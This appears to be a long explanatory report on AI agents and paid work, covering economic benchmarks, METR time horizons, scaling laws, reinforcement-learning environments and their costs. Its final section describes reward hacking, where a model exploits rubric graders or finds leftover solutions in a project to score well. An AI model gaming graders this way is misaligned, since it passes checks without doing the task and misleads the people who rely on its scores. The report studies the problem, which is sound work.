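The choice of occupations makes a large difference to the results. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of design, video and 3D work, in which agents are weak, so an accounts department would learn more from a test that includes invoices. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing occupations by their share of the economy or from O*NET's list. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be worth the price, such as chip design, law and finance. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, days after it finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

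Tests also differ in how much preparation is done for the agent. A Remote Labor Index project comes with a brief and the files the agent needs. In APEX-Agents, a test based on the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, the agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. That is closer to ordinary office work. Epoch's own tasks are closer still, because doing them well depends heavily on house style and judgement that a new employee picks up from examples. An agent that does well with complete instructions may do badly on the same work when it has to discover them itself.

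The same work can score higher or lower depending on the type of grader. A program can check whether a spreadsheet has the right total, but not whether an advertisement would make someone trust a tree surgeon, which was the point of one Remote Labor Index project. Tests graded by programs therefore tend to favour work with a clear right answer. AI developers can also train agents most easily on that kind of work, so scores on it may rise faster than an agent's general usefulness. Language models can grade a wider range of work, but they may be too generous. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full replacement for them.

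Finally, a grader can prefer a piece of work that an employer couldn't accept. Suppose a company asks a clerk and an agent to write to a supplier about an overcharge of £400. The grader prefers the agent's letter because it is clearer and more polite, but it quotes the wrong invoice number, so the company can't send it. If the clerk's letter also has a mistake, the agent may win the comparison even though the company could use neither letter. Someone deciding whether to replace the clerk needs to know how often the company could send the agent's letters without checking them.

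## What does the record of scaling show, and can it continue?

Agents still fail most tests of complete paid work, but believers in scaling care more about how fast the results are improving. The record gives them good reasons for confidence. Researchers can forecast how much better a model will predict text if they make it larger and train it on more data, and the length of the tasks agents can do has been doubling every few months. It is less clear how much of this progress comes from scale, or how much carries over to a job.

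### Scaling laws

A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose an email begins "Please pay the attached" and the next word is "invoice". If the model gives that word a probability of 50%, its loss on the word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If it gives 90%, the loss is 0.11. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

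In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, which included Dario Amodei, found that loss falls smoothly as models, training data and computing power grow. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind put the relationship in this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are penalties for having a limited model and limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers estimate these constants by training many small models, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

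DeepMind's constants give a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The floor, *E*, accounts for 1.69 of that. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85, so at some point a developer needs more data as well as a bigger model. Mechanize's founders later found mistakes in DeepMind's constants, but not in the general shape of the curve.

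A simpler version relates loss to computing power alone, assuming the developer balances model size and data well. Kaplan's group estimated an exponent of about 0.05, which means that ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. Their formula had no minimum loss. Under DeepMind's formula, which has one, ten times the computing power would cut the loss of the 70-billion-weight model by only about 4%.

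These returns diminish steeply, but they can be predicted with a formula, which is true of few other investments in research. Believers in scaling also point out that small falls in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

### Why better prediction doesn't guarantee finished work

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. To support using loss as a measure of progress, he published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. Raschka took the figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

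The figures also show that loss and ability are only loosely connected. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

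Since February 2026 OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, but broader measures of its models' capabilities have shown no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, hypothesise that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of OpenAI's curve may instead be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

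A model's loss can improve without its work becoming more useful, because loss is an average over every token and an employer cares much more about some tokens than others. A model can get better at predicting greetings and commas while still putting the wrong invoice number in a letter. An agent also has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier actions, whereas in pretraining somebody else always wrote the preceding text. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining.

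A developer can therefore forecast its next model's loss, but it has no equation that predicts when that model will be able to do a task such as reconciling a bank account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### The Bitter Lesson

The historical argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that AI researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming those programs.

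In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through a vast number of moves, although many researchers had wanted programs to reason about positions as grandmasters do. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat top Go players. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped designing programs to look for edges and particular shapes, and trained neural networks on images instead.

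Sutton thought the researchers' mistake was understandable. Building expertise into a program usually helps in the short run, and the people who do it find the work satisfying. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a program built around what its designers know eventually stops improving. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't spend years writing special rules for office agents in each occupation if a more general model will soon make them unnecessary. The procedures that rescued Claude's shop might be an example, since they helped a great deal in 2025 but a better model may not need them.

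Yet all of Sutton's examples had an obvious measure of success, such as whether a program won a game or transcribed a word correctly, while much of an accounts clerk's work does not.

The essay also gives little reason to think that today's best method will be the last one needed. Statistical speech recognition relied for decades on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, before neural networks replaced them. Someone who said in 2000 that speech recognition only needed bigger hidden Markov models would have been right about the importance of computing power but wrong about the method. Sutton's own doubts about language models also concern the method.

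### How METR measures time horizons

The evidence closest to actual work is METR's measurement of how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

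P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

*P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and *k* is 1. It would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and a third of 80-hour tasks. (An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of work would show a similar decline.)

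A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

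The human times come from people who are new to the material, whom METR compares to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the company's code might do an "eight-hour" task much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For these reasons, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

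### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

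METR first estimated, in March 2025, a doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. All of these estimates describe very fast growth, but they cover different years and different sets of tasks, so they don't show that progress slowed between January and November.

If a 40-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month by about July 2027 and a working year by about July 2028. This is the most persuasive form of the scaling argument. An agent that fails at a month-long project today might manage it next summer without a conceptual breakthrough, as long as the usual engineering continued.

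However, METR's measurements are becoming less certain as the horizon grows. METR had already warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks. The new tasks are longer, but METR only estimated how long people take to do most of them, since timing people is slow and expensive. Having two specialists do each of 50 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours, about two years of one person's work.

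*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's earlier data to examine how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size amounts to only about four months of progress, so it matters more to an employer buying an agent now than to someone forecasting the next decade. A more serious possibility is that more skilled people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. The data didn't allow ErnestScribbler to test this.

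METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, the model designs a test of AI for METR's researchers to use in their own work, and the staff grade the design. The staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has few tasks of this kind, and it is hard to say how quickly models will improve on them.

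Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects the difference to training. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to tell whether the choice was good.

The gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own employees gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were about six hours for Google (41 times as high) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as high). Naam also found that the gap had grown since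 June.

Naam's comparison isn't exact, because he estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on other tests and the companies judge success in their own ways. The direction of his result is still believable, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. If real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI, then METR's curve can't simply be extended until it reaches the length of a job.

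### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's pilot experiment

Individual tests stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is from models' scores on it, and gives more credit for doing well on hard ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

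The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, a year's gain of 14 points would multiply the horizon by about seven, which is close to METR's tenfold figure.

The agreement is encouraging for believers in scaling, but both measures depend mostly on tasks that are easy to score, and developers can train their models for such tasks. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index, did not meet the standard for an employee on any of the tasks from Epoch AI's own office. A model can improve steadily on a general scale for a long time before it meets an employer's standard.

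METR has also tried to measure how much a newer model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tuned an AI model (gave an existing model further training). People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

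Random assignment makes this better evidence of a model's usefulness than most benchmark scores, because it rules out, for example, that the best programmers chose the newest model. But the experiment was a small pilot with one task and an easily measured goal. It compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also measured the time that people spent working with an agent. Saving 45% of that time could reduce the number of people an employer needs, but the task still took 4.4 hours of a person's time.

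### How much of the progress comes from scale

The curves for time horizons and capability scores plot progress against release dates, so they mix the effect of more chips with that of better algorithms, data, training and scaffolds. OpenAI's loss figures have the same problem. Raschka wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help outsiders tell how much of OpenAI's improvement came from using more compute and how much from using it more efficiently.

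A comparison of two older OpenAI models comes closer to separating the causes. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. That 22-point gain equals about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

This is evidence against the view that larger pretraining runs alone will produce reliable agents. It is compatible with the broad reading of the scaling claim, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, as do reasoning models when they run, and the developer kept the same basic kind of network. The result doesn't show how much of the 22 points came from the extra computation and how much from a better way of using it.

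People also disagree about the more recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

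Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much bigger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in training computation hasn't sped up to the same extent. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling its pace with the same chips would take nine times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the true figure at perhaps ten, because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

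If Cotra is right, AI itself is beginning to produce some of the "ordinary improvements" in the broad reading. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year and still in use. OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later. This explanation covers both episodes, whereas agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the first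 one.

There is a similar dispute about the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect all at once. If so, the rapid fall was partly a one-off, and it would be a mistake to expect the loss to keep falling at the same rate.

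None of this cleanly tests the strict reading. The published scaling laws hold the training recipe fixed, but they measure prediction rather than work. Agents have been tested on work, but in the published results almost everything changes from one model to the next. The record therefore supports the broad reading much more than the strict one.

### Whether the growth can continue

Even on the broad reading, scaling needs more computing power each year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits. Epoch AI assumed that companies would be willing to pay for such a run. By Kaplan's 2020 formula, 10,000 times the computing power would reduce loss by about 37%.

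Paying for larger training runs may be harder. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest in five years would cost about $80 billion. That single run would cost about as much as Anthropic raised in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors will provide such sums only if they expect customers to spend even more, so the labs need agents to be useful well before those agents can replace whole jobs.

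Data is a separate limit, because in DeepMind's formula, making the model larger does not reduce the penalty for limited data. Developers can look for private documents, train on the same text more than once or have models generate new examples. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, though this requires suitable tasks and graders.

Growth could slow without stopping. Suppose, as Aschenbrenner estimated, that computing power and better algorithms each contribute about a threefold gain a year, or ninefold combined. If chips or money became scarce and the gain from computing power fell to 1.5-fold, the combined gain would be 4.5-fold. If time horizons depended only on the combined gain, they would double about every five months instead of every 3.6. A year-long horizon would then arrive in early 2029, roughly nine months later than without the slowdown. The delay would probably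 be longer, because a chip shortage would also limit researchers' experiments and so slow the improvement in algorithms.

### The price of a completed task

METR's time horizons don't take account of what the agent costs to run. For an employer, the agent has to be cheap enough as well as good enough, and the two are connected, since somebody has to check its work and redo the failures. Trying an agent first saves money only if:

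agent's price + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of a person doing the task

Suppose a task would take an accounts clerk five hours at £16 an hour, or £80 in total, and that checking the agent's work takes an hour and costs £16.

| Agent's chance of success | Clerk's work saved, on average | Most the employer could pay the agent per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £16 | Nothing |
| 50% | £40 | £24 |
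| 80% | £64 | £48 |
| 95% | £76 | £60 |

At a 20% success rate, the agent isn't worth using even if it is free. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% would justify spending only about $100 on an attempt at the average $633 project, including the client's time to check it. A 50% success rate would justify spending $316. Better models can therefore be worth a higher price, up to a limit that depends on the wages of the workers they would replace.

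This favours using the best models for expensive work. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's effects to become more uneven as newer models appear. Even on GDPx, their test of work that might be worth such prices, the best score was only 19.3%. A chip company might pay thousands of dollars for an attempt with a one-in-five chance of success if its engineers could quickly tell whether the result was good.

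An accounts department can't afford many failures at that price. It will benefit more from last year's abilities becoming cheap than from a new record on the hardest tasks, and prices have been falling quickly. The most capable agents may therefore take on the work of highly paid specialists first, while employers of clerks wait for a cheaper model that makes fewer mistakes.

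## Can practice in simulated workplaces supply the missing skills?

AI labs are trying to turn language models into capable workers mainly by having them practise. Reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces makes agents better at the work they practise, and often somewhat better at similar work. Nobody has yet shown that it can produce an agent able to take up an unfamiliar job. The biggest obstacle is that the training needs a grader, and much of what employees do is hard to grade.

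### Inside a training environment

An RL environment consists of the files, programs and simulated colleagues a model can use and the actions it can take, such as running code or clicking a button. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. One imitation spreadsheet program can serve hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

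Suppose the task is to add discount codes to an online shop. The environment is a computer with a copy of the shop's software and the tools to edit and run it. The instruction explains what customers should be able to do, and a simulated product manager answers questions about anything unclear. When the model submits its work, the grader runs tests to check that a valid discount code lowers the price, an expired one does not, and the rest of the shop still works. A second language model may use a rubric to check what the tests miss, such as whether the model's code follows the project's conventions.

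Mechanize grades with both tests and a model's judgement. Tests are reliable but need instructions that spell out every detail, while a model's judgement is more flexible but can vary between runs. The first version of a grader is rarely good enough. One faulty grader checked for a parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. Another checked only the original project and gave a zero to a model that had saved its work in a copy. A model trained on such tasks would learn from scores that had little to do with the quality of its work.

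### How scores become a training signal

A single score doesn't tell the training algorithm whether an attempt was better than usual, so the model attempts each task many times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a common way of comparing the attempts:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

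Suppose the model attempts the discount-code task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Result | Number of attempts | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | +1.73 |
| Fail | 6 | −0.58 |

The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the model becomes slightly more likely to produce what it wrote in the two passing attempts and slightly less likely to produce what it wrote in the other six. Over thousands of tasks, habits that tend to help, such as running the tests before finishing, become more common. But each attempt gets a single score, so unnecessary steps in a passing attempt also become more likely. The algorithm needs many comparisons to separate useful steps from those that just happened to be in passing attempts, and longer tasks make this harder.

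If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. So labs need harder tasks as their models improve, and a model that always fails at a job has to start with easier parts of it.

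Researchers disagree about whether practice teaches a model new skills or makes existing ones more dependable, because the algorithm can only reward something the model has already managed to do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects when they trained models on mathematics. Most often, a model became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it within 1,024 attempts, probably because it had stopped trying some approaches. But on a planning task called BoxNet, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Employers would often be happy with the more common result, because tasks such as paying an invoice need to be done right the first time, though it wouldn't help with work the model had never got right.

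### Mechanize's argument for more environments

Mechanize's founders think agents need to train in many more environments, and much more varied ones. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they compare today's reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, developers trained a separate model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on a much larger and more varied body of text, and could do many tasks when given a few examples. The founders expect that training across thousands of different environments will likewise produce agents that adapt quickly to new work.

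The founders accept that agents trained by reinforcement learning are often good only at what they have practised. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) calls this "a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power, and the founders believe that agents now similarly lack practice.

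Barnett and colleagues estimate that a lab would need enough tasks to keep a person working nonstop for about 10,000 years to spend as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. By comparison, the roughly 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. If the average task took a person eight hours, the lab would need about 11 million tasks. At Mechanize's pace of about a week per task, building them all by hand would take more than 200,000 years of engineers' time.

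The founders therefore proposed "replication training", in which a model copies existing software from a detailed specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. There is plenty of software to copy, and copying a large program would give a model practice in following long instructions and recovering from its own mistakes. But the founders doubted that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or to plan outside software.

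Their comparison with GPT-3 has a similar weakness. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, which covered almost every subject. There is no comparable stock of office work with a correct grader, and software is unusually easy work to copy and check.

### What environments cost and who buys them

Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, while a detailed copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Labs pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

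The computing power for practising a task may cost more than buying the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), Mechanize's founders assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 for one training run, or $2,400 for five. They concluded that it made little sense to save money on the task, and predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. It also advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for the engineers who build them. A week of one engineer's work costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone, so Mechanize must charge well above the usual range or sell each task more than once.

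AI labs are the main buyers of these environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites to develop its ChatGPT Agent, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) estimated that the six biggest Chinese labs spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, and argued that the US government should stop those sales.

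Paying experts is a large part of the cost. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering lawyers that rate to teach and grade models. Dagher describes a project in which the training-data company Mercor had 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms. At $400 an hour and eight hours a day, one lawyer's work on such a project would cost $16,000 to $32,000.

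Mercor, which raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, now helps other businesses test and train agents. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), predicted that "every job in the economy will need its own agents". That forecast is good for Mercor, which sells training one profession at a time, but it is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's hope that enough practice will produce agents that can adapt to any job.

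### What more computing power buys

Labs can now predict some of the returns to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments used more than 400,000 chip-hours, found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

*R* is the pass rate after training with computing power *C*. *R₀* is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is.

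The best training recipe in the study had a ceiling of 61%. Suppose a model starts at 21% and *B* is 1. It reaches 41% when *C* equals *M* and 57% with ten times as much computing power. Another tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points, bringing it to just under 61%.

The ceiling applies to a particular model, recipe and set of training problems. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also raised it. This is evidence against the strict reading of the scaling claim and for the broad one, because extra training eventually achieves little unless the developer also improves something else. The main experiments used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so the curve may not describe office work.

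Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported steadier gains. Each doubling of the amount of training raised the model's pass rate on its training tasks by about the same number of percentage points. The model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not practised. The two results are compatible, since the middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like Meta's curve, and a pass rate can't rise above 100%. Cheng and colleagues found that both shapes can fit the data, and that forecasts based on them were more dependable for mathematics than for coding and planning.

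Meta greatly increased the computing power for training its later model, Muse Spark 1.2, on coding tasks and also widened the range of environments, according to *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). Because Meta made both changes at once, outsiders can't separate their effects.

### Whether skill carries over to other work

Several experiments support Mechanize's emphasis on variety. *RLVE* (2025) describes training four models on increasingly large collections of environments, each of which could generate unlimited problems and check the answers. All four did better on 50 unfamiliar environments as the collection grew, and adding more problems from the same environments was not enough to produce the same improvement. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 coding problems of four kinds did better on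 mathematics, which was not part of this training, than one trained on 20,000 problems of a single kind.

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), Surge AI, another seller of training data, trained a model on something closer to office work, a simulated customer support department with 23 tools. The model's pass rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and it gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests. The largest gain was on simulated customer service for a shop, which is much like the work it had practised. But it also gained 6.8 points on a more varied test of tool use, so it probably learned something more general. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests after training on about 2,000 tasks in artificial environments.

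Practice can also make a model worse at other work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that had each practised in a single environment, and most improved in unfamiliar ones too. But the average score in an imitation online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25 for agents that had practised in BabyAI, a simple world where agents follow instructions to move around and handle objects. These agents had trouble using the actions the shop allowed. Cheng and colleagues found that training two models on the same mathematics problems moved their scores in opposite directions on many other tests, so a lab can't assume that what worked for one model will work for another.

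Agents may also learn a routine without learning the reason for it. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents coped well with small changes to the rules they had practised under. They did much worse when they had to use two tools in the reverse order, even though the documentation explained the new order. An accounts agent could have the same problem if it trained at a company where managers approve an invoice before the clerk enters it, then moved to one where the clerk enters it first. A human clerk might get the order wrong once or twice, but would probably not need thousands of practice invoices to learn it.

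Simulated offices can also contain too little irrelevant information. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes a pharmaceutical company reconstructed from a real company's records. When experts picked out the files for each task, as test designers usually do, agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria. When agents had everything the employee could see, they met 68.0%. Adding irrelevant information to the training may help. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that small amounts of it in an agent's training environments made the agent perform better in other fields.

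Variety clearly helps, but the gains on outside tests are mostly under ten points, and many of those tests resemble the training. Most of the experiments used small models, so the labs' largest models might still learn more from thousands of environments. The experiments also don't show that variety can replace practice in the job itself, which Mechanize's plan requires.

### Work that is hard to grade

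When Mechanize announced its plans, Barnett and colleagues said its simulations would include long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success". Such tasks are difficult to use for training. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that even in software, a grader can't easily judge whether code will be simple to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want. Much office work, such as keeping a supplier's trust after a dispute, is even harder to grade.

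Few work tasks have even a public test for agents. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 current public tests covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET's database, or about 5%. Many of the rest are physical, but the tests also covered only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations. Mercor couldn't count labs' private tests, and it benefits from showing that more tests are needed.

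Some experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, even though many of their tasks were short enough that the model should have been able to do them. In 2025, METR suggested that one reason was that code can pass an automatic test without being good enough to use.

Long projects are also difficult to simulate, though the cost may be manageable. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether an agent would need a month-long environment to learn month-long work, and thought the cost would be "astronomical". But if a project used 100 times as many tokens as the one in Mechanize's calculation, 64 attempts would cost $48,000, which a large lab could afford for some valuable tasks. Simulating the consequences of an agent's actions would be much harder. To grade how an agent handled a supplier over six months, the environment would need to predict how real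 suppliers react, and the agent would learn any mistakes in that prediction.

### Expert rubrics and reward hacking

For tasks whose answers a program can't check, the labs mainly have experts write rubrics and language models apply them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard training method. A doctor, for instance, can list what a good reply to a patient should contain, and a model can use the list to grade thousands of replies. This lets labs train models for many more occupations, but it also makes reward hacking easier, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. Reward hacking can happen with automatic tests too, for example when a coding model finds the solution in a later version of the project that someone forgot to remove.

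*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the problem with a simple equation:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random grading errors tend to average out over many attempts, but bias doesn't. If the grader slightly favors long answers, they will tend to score above the group's average, and the algorithm will make them more likely each time. A small bias in grading can therefore lead the model to write long answers routinely. This flaw in the training can arise without any intention to deceive.

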